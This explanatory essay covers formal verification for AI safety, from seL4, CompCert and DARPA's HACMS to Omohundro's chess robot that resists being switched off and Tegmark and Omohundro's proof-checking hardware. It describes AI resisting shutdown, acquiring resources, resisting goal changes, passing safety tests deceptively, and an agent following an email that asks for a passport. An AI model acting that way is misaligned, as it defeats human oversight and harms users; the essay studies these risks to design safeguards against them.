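# Formal methods for AI safety: Omohundro's proposal and whether advanced AI can be verified

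## What does it mean to prove that a system is safe?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model covers. It is one of the formal methods, a family of mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and verifying computer systems. Computer scientists have written such proofs since the 1960s, and engineers have applied formal verification to processors, operating systems, compilers and aircraft software.

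The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued since the early 2010s that a powerful AI system needs a mathematical proof of its safety before anyone deploys it. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he wrote that a rigorously correct argument for a system's safety is a mathematical proof, and that he saw no other way to become confident enough to deploy such a system responsibly. He and the physicist Max Tegmark later extended the proposal to software, hardware and institutions. Other researchers doubt that anyone can verify advanced AI at all. Much of the disagreement is about what a proof about a machine establishes, which is easiest to see in systems far simpler than an AI.

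### The parts of a verification

A safety proof is about a mathematical model of a system, not the physical chip or running program itself. A verifier first writes the model, which describes how the system moves from one state to the next. A specification then states, in the same mathematical language, what the system must or must not do. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the model meets the specification. A program called a proof checker goes through the chain and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of logic. The checker can be small even when the proof is enormous, because checking a step is much easier than finding it.

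Testing, by contrast, checks a system only on the inputs the tester tries, which for most systems are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A single Intel instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues note in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009). Before the first Core i7 chips existed, Intel's engineers tested the design in a full-chip simulation that ran at two or three cycles a second. All their simulation on a large server farm covered no more than a few minutes of the finished chip's running time. A proof covers all 2¹⁶⁰ cases at once because it treats the inputs as symbols, much as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers.

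A proof covers only what the model includes. A model of a chip leaves out heat and stray radiation unless someone adds them. A test on the real chip includes them automatically, so engineers keep testing even when they have a proof.

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can certify every true property of the kind it handles. When engineers cannot have both, they usually keep soundness. Astrée, a tool that looks for runtime errors in C programs, is sound. According to AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert*, it never misses an error of the kinds it covers, but it sometimes raises a false alarm. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though, since a compiler that rejects every program would count as verified, as Leroy (2009) points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*.

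The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to show that a system is safe: the checker, the specification, the assumptions and the hardware. A good proof makes this base smaller but never eliminates it.

People find proofs in several ways. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person writes the argument step by step while the software checks each step and fills in routine ones. This can establish almost any property, but it takes a lot of work. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, judged that it required PhD-level expertise and scaled to programs of around 100,000 lines. Model checking needs much less human work. A program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and, if one violates the specification, returns the path that leads there. However, the number of states grows explosively with the size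 of the system.

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are either true or false and searches for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. To verify a system, an engineer encodes its behaviour in such a formula, often with one variable for each relevant bit of memory, and adds the claim that the property being checked fails. Any assignment the solver finds is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, but heuristics have become very good. Fisher and colleagues cite a comparison on one machine in which the best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 competition problems and the best solver of 2011 needed 40 seconds. SMT solvers extend the idea to integers, arrays and other structures.

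### A spending limit

Suppose an AI agent is allowed to spend up to 100 units of money. A small program keeps a running total *s* of what the agent has spent, starting at 0. When the agent asks to pay *c*, the program checks whether *s* + *c* ≤ 100. If so, the payment goes through and *s* becomes *s* + *c*. Otherwise, the program refuses the payment and *s* stays the same.

We can prove by induction on the number of requests that *s* never exceeds 100. At the start *s* is 0, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds before some request. If the program refuses the request, *s* does not change. If the program accepts it, the new value is *s* + *c*, which the program has just checked is at most 100. The claim still holds in both cases, so it holds after any number of requests, of any size, in any order. A second induction shows that *s* always equals the money actually spent, because both start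 at 0 and each accepted payment adds *c* to both. Together the two results guarantee that the agent never spends more than 100 units.

A programmer might store these numbers in 8 bits, which can hold the values 0 to 255. A sum above 255 wraps round to start again from 0. If the agent has spent 90 and requests a payment of 200, the true sum is 290, but the machine computes 290 − 256 = 34 and allows the payment because 34 is at most 100.

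The first theorem still holds. The record now reads 34, and it can never exceed the limit of 100 because the program stores only sums that have passed the check. The second theorem fails, because the agent has spent 290 units and the record shows 34. Both proofs were valid for a model with unbounded integers, which the machine does not have.

Testing could easily have missed the fault as well, because no payment of 155 or less can trigger it. A SAT solver given the 8-bit version would immediately return a counterexample such as *s* = 90 and *c* = 200. The fix is to compare *c* with 100 − *s*, which cannot wrap because *s* never exceeds 100, and then redo the proof with integers that behave like the machine's.

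### The record before AI wrote proofs

Until AI systems began to write formal proofs in quantity, in 2025 and 2026, verification was slow expert work, and only strong reasons could justify the expense. Intel got such a reason in 1994, when it emerged that its Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. The company at first called the problem extremely minor, but after weeks of mockery it agreed to replace the faulty chips, which cost it $475 million. The processor took the digits of a quotient from a lookup table, and Intel blamed a script that had dropped five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) locates the fault in the chip's circuitry and attributes it instead to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, which left out 16 entries, five of which caused wrong answers.

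According to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, the company has focused on formal verification of arithmetic circuits ever since. For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues made proof the main check on the unit that carries out the processor's computations, which has more than 2,700 distinct internal instructions. They dropped the usual large-scale random testing of that unit entirely. The work took about twenty person-years, with a team about as large as testing would have needed. Three bugs still reached the physical chip, the lowest number for any major part of the design, and tests of the whole processor caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues traced three of the five to wrong specifications and two to proofs that they had not finished in time.

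What a proof guarantees depends on its specification, and a circuit proved to compute every result correctly can still leak data. After the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from processors through side effects of their operation, Bar Kama and Kaivola used Intel's verification technique to look for data leaks in the same kind of unit. They found potential leaks that nobody had known about.

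Software verification followed hardware verification, and its best-known case is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) specified abstractly what the kernel should do on each request and proved in Isabelle that their C code never does anything else. The argument works like the one for the spending limit. Whenever the C code and the specification start in matching states, any step the code takes matches a step the specification allows, and the two end in matching states again. The proof needed more than 150 invariants (facts that every step preserves), while the spending limit needed two. The model let user programs do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. If the proof's assumptions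 hold, the kernel cannot crash or fall into an infinite loop, and no malformed request can subvert it.

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries and 11 into the seL4 proof itself. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take 6. Ordinary use had already exposed 16 defects, and verification exposed another 144.

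Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the handling of the processor's caches, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were all correct. The team later proved that the compiled program matches the C code on one processor architecture, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct there. It also proved that the kernel, suitably configured, stops one program from reading or altering another's data without permission, although this proof does not cover leaks through timing. Klein and colleagues accept the objection that a proof of this kind shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is a third of the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it more easily, and that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs.

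CompCert, Leroy's verified C compiler, addressed a different source of error. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a program that has been proved correct. Leroy proved that if the source program never does anything undefined, such as writing past the end of an array, any code CompCert produces from it behaves as the source program does. The work took three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, about three-quarters of them proof. By AbsInt's count, the development later grew to 100,000 lines and six person-years. In 2017 the compiler qualified for use in a nuclear-energy project.

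In Leroy's compiler, unverified code handles one hard step, assigning variables to the processor's registers. A small verified checker aborts the compilation if the assignment is wrong. Proof-carrying code also relies on an answer being easier to check than to find. Each program arrives with a proof, which the recipient checks before running the program.

Leroy listed what one still had to trust: the formal definitions of C and of the target assembly language, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the software that turned the Coq text into a runnable compiler, and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq and most about the definitions. A later experiment, described by Fisher and colleagues, supported his view. The programming-language researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and in 2011 reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, all in its unverified front end and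 its model of the hardware. In the verified middle part, six years of processor time revealed none of the errors that Regehr found in every other compiler. This is strong evidence that a proof rules out the errors it covers, and that the remaining errors are concentrated in what the proof assumes.

Neither project had yet faced a determined attacker. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, arranged such a test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which aimed to protect vehicles against remote hacking. It first gave a "red team" of professional attackers six weeks with the vehicles and their source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in mid-flight. Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, largely in a language whose design rules out memory errors.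 They proved that the aircraft discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every proper message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. The red team tried for another six weeks and could not break in.

The harder test was on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Engineers ran seL4 on its mission computer and put the unverified camera software, running on ordinary Linux, in a sealed compartment. The red team then received full control of that compartment. In February 2017 they attacked the helicopter in flight, using rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick. Two test pilots were on board, according to DARPA (2025). The attack compromised some subsystems but never affected the aircraft's safe operation. Computerworld reported that the air vehicles' share of the programme cost $18 million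 over four and a half years.

A failed attack is only a test, though a severe one. The proofs also covered less than the phrase "verified helicopter" might suggest. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access, and they did not consider radio jamming. Most of the software on board had no proof, and the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole vehicle remained informal, as the seL4 team acknowledges in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. The method suits properties that isolation alone can enforce. It kept a hostile camera program away from the flight controls, but it did not establish whether the program correctly identified what was in its images.

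The other limit was the amount of work that proofs required. seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, and a verified version of the cryptographic function SHA-256 needed 14,400 lines of proof for 407 lines of code. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government research programme, takes HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attack on real systems. She adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and that AI tools now stand to change this.

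## Why does Omohundro think advanced AI needs mathematical proof?

Omohundro's case for proof grew out of his earlier argument that ordinary precautions against a capable AI would fail. He made that argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008). He argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because almost any goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and gather resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

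### A chess robot that resists being switched off

His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In the slides for *Minds Making Minds* (2011), he gave it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The robot's utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. A system that is rational in the economist's sense picks the action with the highest expected utility.

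Suppose someone now tries to unplug the robot. Let *V* be the utility the robot can expect from future games if it stays on, *p* the probability that resisting works, and *c* the utility that resisting costs. Allowing it adds nothing, while resisting adds *pV* − *c* on average, so the robot resists whenever *pV* > *c*. All of *V* comes from chess, so the robot can have a reason to resist even though nobody told it to value its own survival.

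The other drives follow in the same way. The robot would acquire more computers and copy itself because both lead to more chess. It would resist changes to its goal, such as a switch to checkers, because they would lead to less chess. In a talk in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that such a machine would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

Omohundro argued that an AI would be rational in this sense because irrational agents lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Competitors exploit such flaws when they find them, and he expected a self-improving AI to look for its own flaws first and remove them. In the 2011 slides he conceded that full rationality takes too much computation, because the number of possible futures to compare grows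 exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Real systems can only approximate it, but he thought they would have the same drives.

As the inequality shows, the argument applies only to a system that maximises a score over outcomes in the world, gets no score for obeying, and acts effectively enough that *p* is not negligible. Omohundro listed several assumptions of this kind on his slides. A capable AI designed differently might not have these drives, so the argument establishes a danger that a designer must rule out, but not how many real systems would be dangerous.

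Omohundro thought the danger was the normal case. He developed the point in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), which a journal published in 2014. The publisher's summary, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), quotes him as writing that most simple utility functions will cause harmful behaviour. It also quotes the reply he said roboticists commonly give to nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!", a precaution that the chess robot defeats.

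### From barriers to theorems

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro said he thought designers had no hope of even stopping an AI from improving itself. If they put its code behind an operating-system barrier, the AI would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the forbidden computing, or add a new layer of software on top of its existing code and change that layer instead.

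Three years later, Omohundro included a limit on self-improvement in his list of properties to prove. A barrier of the kind he dismissed in 2008 blocks only the routes its designer thought of. A theorem that no run of a program ever does a certain thing also covers the other routes, as long as they lie within the model, and it holds however clever the program is. In slides for a 2014 talk, also called *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro wrote that mathematics, physics and cryptography would keep superintelligences from being all-powerful. He put the computing capacity of the visible universe at 10¹²² operations. Trying every combination of 500 bits one at a time takes more than that, 2⁵⁰⁰ or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

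"Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on," Omohundro warned in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013). He argued that a system with a motive to break its constraints would steer towards states where the model misdescribes the machine. In his example from cryptography, two virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical computer) were supposed to be separate, but the model of their separation left out the processor's instruction cache. Researchers had shown that one virtual machine could extract a secret key from the other by observing traces in that cache.

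Omohundro therefore wanted both a proof that the system obeys its constraints and a utility function that gives it no reason to resist them. He thought the utility function inadequate alone. A system may favour obedience and still fail to find the actions that achieve it, or its model of the world may differ from ours, so that it interprets the constraint differently. A proof holds relative to the designers' own model. This position is more cautious than claiming that mathematics can constrain any system, and it relies partly on the kind of value-shaping that he treats as insufficient in his later writings.

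### The argument from conviction

The 2013 post called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. By 2015, in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro was calling it the only path that appeared to be open. The argument for the stronger claim takes a few sentences in the essay and runs as follows:

1. Future intelligent systems could do great harm, so to deploy one responsibly we must be very convinced that it is safe. It is not enough that it is in fact safe.
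2. To be convinced in this way, we need a very convincing argument for its safety.
3. If that argument is rigorously correct, it is a mathematical proof.
4. Therefore, before deploying an advanced system, we need a mathematical proof that it is safe.

His example of a system that fails the first requirement is an AI that learns human morality by reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for some actions and adjusts it to earn more reward. He wrote that such an AI might be safe, but that it is hard to see how we could become confident enough in its safety to deploy it. The training might produce an AI that has learned to treat people well, or one that has learned to do whatever earns its trainers' approval. If the two would behave alike in every situation the trainers set up, we could not tell from the training record which one we had.

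The first premise is hard to dispute when the possible harm is very large and irreversible, but some of the people most alarmed about AI accept it and still reject the conclusion. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." It argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the real world works. It also argues that society may reasonably take justified risks. Its case for stopping is that the danger is extreme and likely, which doesn't depend on any standard of proof.

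### Does a convincing argument have to be a proof?

The third step is the weak one. A rigorously correct argument is a proof if "rigorously correct" means that the conclusion follows from the premises with certainty. But people have good reason to rely on many arguments that don't meet that standard. The case for an airliner's safety combines proofs about some of its software with stress calculations, bench tests, test flights and the accident record of earlier aircraft. The case for a nuclear reactor is similar. Both can justify a great deal of confidence without being deductions from axioms.

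Omohundro made a version of this point in his 2013 post on proof. He wrote that physical systems can only be constrained probabilistically, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit of memory, and that the best to hope for is a strict bound on the probability of a bad outcome. Engineers can lower that probability with redundancy, as in the early Univac I computer, which did each computation in two arithmetic units and compared the results. But somebody has to measure how often a unit fails and whether the two fail independently, because a proof can't establish either. Even an ideal safety case of the kind he wanted would therefore need both a theorem and evidence that the theorem's model fits the machine.

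Later statements of the proposal are less guarded. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said that by proof he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not the weak sense of persuading a judge. Yet *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) compares the regulation it proposes to drug approval, where a company must prove to government-appointed experts that its product meets safety standards. Drug companies mostly offer statistical evidence from clinical trials, which is proof only in the weak sense that Tegmark set aside.

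One difficulty with holding AI to the standard of aircraft and drugs is that a clean record establishes little about rare disasters. A system that fails with probability *p* on each independent trial passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *pn* exceeds about 3. So 1,000 trials without a failure make a failure rate above 0.3% implausible but are little evidence against lower ones. Aviation has better figures because it can draw on many millions of flights, including the crashes that investigators learned from. Nobody would have time to build up such a record for an AI that could do irreversible harm on its first serious failure.

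Omohundro's main reply concerns adversaries. The calculation above assumes that the trials resemble later use, but an attacker looks for the unusual case that the trials missed. The AI may itself be the adversary. If the chess robot could recognise a safety test, it would let the testers switch it off, because a robot that resisted would not be allowed to play. Safe and unsafe robots would then produce the same clean record. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change their odds, so a thousand more clean tests would not make it any more likely that the robot is safe.

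A proof is different because its value does not depend on who produced it or why. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AGI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem." Commenting on *Provably Safe AI*, a review of their paper on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro added that anybody can create a proof and others can check it without trusting its creator. He later argued in *Regulating AGI* that legal liability will stop working against AGI, which could hide its origins and act strategically, and that provable constraints should take over. Liability law, like aviation, corrects mistakes after they happen, which requires somebody to find out what happened and who was responsible.

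This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on an AI's behaviour in tests, but it does not fully defend the third premise. Some evidence is out of the AI's reach, such as measurements of hardware it has never had access to, and a mixed safety case could rest on that. Proof is not entirely safe from manipulation either, because an adversary that cannot forge a theorem can still exploit a true one that leaves something out. Omohundro illustrated this with a trick that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his Turing Award lecture. Thompson's doctored compiler inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled Unix, and reproduced its own malicious changes whenever it compiled a clean copy of the compiler. The source code of both programs could be proved correct and the backdoor would still be there. Omohundro concluded that trust has to start from a proof checker short enough for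 people to inspect directly and then extend, by proof, through every level of the system.

Critics say that this only moves the problem. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this complaint about guaranteed safe AI, a later framework in which a verifier proves that a system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. Someone must still be convinced that the model matches the world, and the speaker would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. The complaint also applies to the 2015 argument. But moving a problem can be progress. It was for the seL4 microkernel, because its specification was easier to examine than its code. The same could be true of advanced AI if its specification and model turn out to be simpler than the AI.

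### Is a system without a proof probably unsafe?

By 2023 Omohundro had a second argument. He and Tegmark write that if no proof of a system's safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find its vulnerabilities and exploit them. The idea is that a complex system is seldom secure by accident, so if it is secure there is a reason, and a proof is a written statement of that reason.

For ordinary software, seL4's hidden defects and the red team's early successes against DARPA's vehicles support their claim. But neither case shows that the absence of a known proof makes a system unsafe. A proof may exist that nobody has found. Whether every safe system must have one is a question of logic, and Omohundro appeals to a theorem of Gödel's to answer it. The property being proved may also be the wrong one. The LessWrong review points out that a harmless system can fail a specification that is stricter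 than necessary, and a dangerous system can meet one that is too weak. The claim is best read as a rule of thumb about complicated software that faces capable attackers. It therefore gives more direct support for requiring proofs about the computers an AI might attack than for requiring a proof about the AI's own conduct.

### The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy

Proving anything about a powerful AI would require new hardware, new verification tools and a precise account of what people value, and Omohundro thought that producing these would probably require powerful AI. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he compared this problem to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete. Ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand. Omohundro proposed building a series of AI systems, each with a proof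 of safety, and using each one to help build a more powerful and less limited successor.

The 2011 slides give the order of work:

1. People build a first system, *S*₁, with tight limits and provable safety properties, on standard hardware.
2. They use *S*₁ to design better hardware, since the computers of the day were not built for accurate formal modelling. They also use it to work on human utility functions, a "social contract" for AGIs and a "global immune system" against dangerous ones.
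3. They use *S*₁ to design *S*₂, which has fewer constraints and stronger formal guarantees.
4. *S*₂ improves on all these designs and helps to design *S*₃, and so on.

Each limit on early systems addresses one of the drives. The right-hand column of the table shows how a verifier might state each limit.

| Limit | Drive it opposes | What the proof would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on specified hardware | Replication | The program halts on any machine that is not on a fixed list |
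| Use only specified resources | Resource acquisition | Memory and processor time never exceed fixed totals |
| Shut down in specified conditions | Self-protection | When a listed condition holds, the program stops within a fixed number of steps |
| Improve itself only in specified ways | Self-improvement | The code changes only through a procedure that rejects unlisted kinds of change |
| Start no computation that breaks the other limits | All of these, through a proxy | Every process the program launches is under the same limits |

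The last row closes the loophole from the 2008 talk, in which a system forbidden to modify itself builds another agent to do the work. The 2015 essay also lists a ban on autonomous replication. As a general fallback, Omohundro suggested that a system should shut itself down whenever its surroundings fall outside a tightly specified range.

These limits are much easier to formalise than good conduct because they concern things that a model of a computer already contains, such as memory addresses, running processes and the number of steps executed. Most of them are invariants, like the rule that an agent's spending never exceeds 100 units, and a verifier can prove them without knowing what the AI is reasoning about. Omohundro noted that designers can in principle impose them on a system whatever its utility function is. The rule "Do not harm people", by contrast, refers to things outside the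 machine, so proving that a system obeys it would require a mathematical description of people, of harm, and of how a given output could harm people.

The same feature limits what the proofs achieve. *S*₁ is useful only because people act on what it produces, and none of the constraints in the table limits what it may write. It could stay within its memory allowance, run on the right machine, shut down on request, and still give its users a flawed design for *S*₂. A proof checker would catch the flaw if the design violated its specification, but not if the specification itself were wrong. Omohundro wanted the early systems to help with specifications too, by modelling human values and forms of government. A commenter on the LessWrong review wrote that we can avoid trusting an AI once we have a specification that the checker understands, but he expected to need an AI to generate the right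 specification.

The series therefore resembles a proof by induction, except that the property to be proved changes at each step. Each successor may do things its predecessor could not, so it needs a new definition of safety. Confidence in *S*₁ carries over to *S*₂ only if people can judge the new definition for themselves.

Omohundro acknowledged that his proposal was far from complete. He thought formalising human strengths and virtues would take much more study, and he hoped for help from positive psychology, a field formally introduced only in 1998. He also thought that catching dangerous systems early might require pervasive surveillance, and hoped that intelligent systems could limit it to precisely specified behaviour while provably keeping everything else private. In the 2015 essay he said that safety properties were harder to specify for advanced systems that engage directly with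 the world, and promised to present approaches later. His fullest answer came eight years later in his paper with Tegmark, which shifted much of what had to be proved from the AI to the machines it would need in order to act.

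## How would Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe infrastructure work?

Tegmark and Omohundro write in their 2023 paper that an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. Most harmful actions need equipment, such as a processor, a drone or a laboratory instrument. They propose building that equipment so that it cannot act until it has checked a proof that the action is permitted.

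Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant system" for any hardware, software, social arrangement or mixture of these that provably meets a formal specification. The program that limits an agent's spending would qualify once someone had fixed its arithmetic. The rest of their design covers how to produce such systems at scale and how to prevent computers from running anything else.

### Code that carries its own proof

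The software part is proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that the recipient can check. George Necula developed the idea at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro credit his 1998 thesis, but *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) had already described a working version.

They applied the method to packet filters, small programs that inspect incoming network packets and select the ones meant for a user's application. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, where a stray write to memory can damage the rest of the system. The standard solution was to run them in an interpreter that checked every step, which was safe but slow.

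Necula and Lee moved all the checking to the moment the program arrives. The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy with three parts:

- a procedure that turns any submitted program into a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program is safe
- the rules of inference that a proof may use
- a precondition, which describes what the kernel promises will be true when the program starts

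In their small example, the kernel keeps a table with two entries for each user process: a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. The process may read both, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Someone submits a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data word when the tag allows it. The kernel will start the program with the tag's address in a register, *r*. Working backwards through the instructions, it derives a formula that must hold for every *r* and every state of memory that satisfy the precondition:

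readable(*r* + 8) and readable(*r* + 8 − 8) and (if the tag at *r* + 8 − 8 is not 0, then writable(*r* + 8))

The "+ 8 − 8" appears because the program calculates the data word's address first and then steps back to find the tag. The proof therefore has to show that *r* + 8 − 8 = *r*. In the machine's wrap-around arithmetic, this holds only if *r* is a valid 64-bit value, which the precondition guarantees. The rest follows from the precondition. The kernel checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds, using a checker about five pages long.

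Suppose an attacker deletes the instruction that tests the tag. The kernel derives the formula from the program it actually received, so the formula now requires writable(*r* + 8) unconditionally. The old proof doesn't establish this, and no new one can, because the precondition guarantees write access only when the tag is not zero. If an attacker alters the code and still supplies a valid proof, the altered program is also safe. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, contrasts this with cryptographic signatures, which establish who produced a program. He notes that even trusted people make mistakes and some act maliciously.

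Necula and Lee tested four realistic filters. Each needed a single check of one to three milliseconds, then ran about ten times as fast as its interpreted equivalent. For one filter, the time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on their network. But the filters had at most 47 instructions and no loops, and the policy covered little more than memory access. Necula and Lee described generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, sometimes stopped until a programmer added a fact about arithmetic. Tegmark and Omohundro are relying on machine learning to remove this obstacle and extend the method to much richer properties.

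### Who does which task

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of proof-carrying code into four tasks.

| Task | Who did it in 2023 | Who does it in their plan |
|---|---|---|
| Find the algorithm and the knowledge it needs | People, though machine learning was already better at many tasks | AI |
| Write the specification | People | People, with AI helping to spot omissions |
| Write the code | People, with AI assistants | AI |
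| Prove that the code meets the specification | People, with proof software | AI |

AI never writes the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of the checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, which is 300 lines of Python and can check proofs in any area of ordinary mathematics. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the code or the proof, either of which might be too long for anyone to read. Tegmark kept the same division of labour in a November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*.

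It makes sense to separate finding a proof from checking it because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. If each symbol can take two values, there are 2⁴⁰ possible proofs of 40 symbols, about a trillion. Splitting the problem into two independent halves of 20 symbols reduces this to 2 × 2²⁰ candidates, about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expect such splits to be common in software, because good programmers already build large programs from small functions and have an informal argument for why each one works.

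The help with specifications deserves more suspicion than they give it, because the checker cannot catch a loophole in the specification itself.

### From programs to devices

A proof checker protects a computer only if the computer cannot run unchecked programs. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want provably compliant hardware, which operates under a provable contract. The contract is a formal rule that secure hardware checks before allowing a physical action. They took the name from smart contracts, programs that control entries in a digital ledger and that a blockchain network executes exactly as written. A provable contract could control a robot or a factory. Depending on the rule, the hardware might require a cryptographic signature, a proof-carrying program, or a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

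Several of their sample contracts don't require understanding how an AI works. A chip with a secure clock could stop running a program after its expiry date. A chip with a secure location sensor could stop working outside approved places. A third design, which they credit to Anthony Aguirre, makes a processor consume a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so whoever issues the tokens can slow it down. If the tokens also expire quickly, the issuer can shut down every dependent system by stopping the supply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to breeding bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

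Rules like these will need amending, and an attacker who could amend them could remove any rule that stood in the way. Provable meta-contracts are formal rules about how people may create or change other contracts. One might set out a voting procedure for amendments, and another might require contracts to obey local law. At the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values. A program can easily check that two-thirds of the keyholders on a list have signed an amendment, but nobody has a formal definition of basic human values.

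Omohundro wants such contracts to take over from liability law, and he expects AGI's skill at proving theorems to make them practical.

### A program arrives at a data-centre chip

Tegmark and Omohundro write that a graphics processor (GPU) built as provably compliant hardware should be able to run only proof-carrying code that meets its specification. They do not set out a procedure, but Necula's procedure suggests one. Suppose an untrusted AI submits a program to a chip whose specification requires programs to stay within a fixed amount of memory, send data only to listed addresses, and halt by a certain date.

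1. The AI sends the program together with a proof.
2. A protected part of the chip derives, from the program and the stored specification, the exact statement that the proof must establish. The AI has no say in this, so it cannot prove something easier instead.
3. The proof checker goes through the proof line by line.
4. If every step is valid and the proof ends in the required statement, the chip runs the program it has just examined. It can keep a record of the result, so that it checks each program only once.
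5. If any step is invalid, or the proof establishes something else, the program does not start. The AI may receive an error message and try again.

An AI can't get an unsafe program past the chip by trying repeatedly, because a false statement has no valid proof. By contrast, someone who keeps submitting bad programs to a human reviewer, or to a test that is right 99% of the time, will eventually get one through. The chip's check is sound but not complete, so honest users will also be unable to run a harmless program if its author can't find a proof.

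An accepted program meets the specification, regardless of the motives of the AI or person that wrote it, provided that the checker accepts only valid proofs, the rules of inference never lead from true statements to false ones, and the chip behaves as modeled.

An AI's motives still matter wherever the specification leaves it a choice, as they did for the first system in Omohundro's scaffolding strategy. For example, a program could obey every rule and still send a misleading report to a listed address. A hostile AI would look for the most harmful program that the specification allows, so the specification has to prevent harm even when such an AI writes the program. This is a much higher standard than ordinary software specifications have to meet.

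*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same check to individual actions. In this framework, an AI agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, its only channel to the outside world. Before using a tool, the agent must prove that the action respects a formal contract, however the outside world responds. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

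In an illustrative session, the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later it reads an email asking for the passport and tries to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the trick, because each action would require the agent to prove a false statement. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold for every possible agent, including malicious ones, provided that the Airlock, its proof checker and the tool descriptions are correct.

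Both parties agree at the start on an AI model and a prompt for rating hotels, and they treat the model's rating as the truth. The theorem guarantees that the hotel's recorded rating is 7, but not that the hotel is pleasant. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for an AI's answers, in which a machine-checkable proof accompanies each answer.

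### What happens to neural networks?

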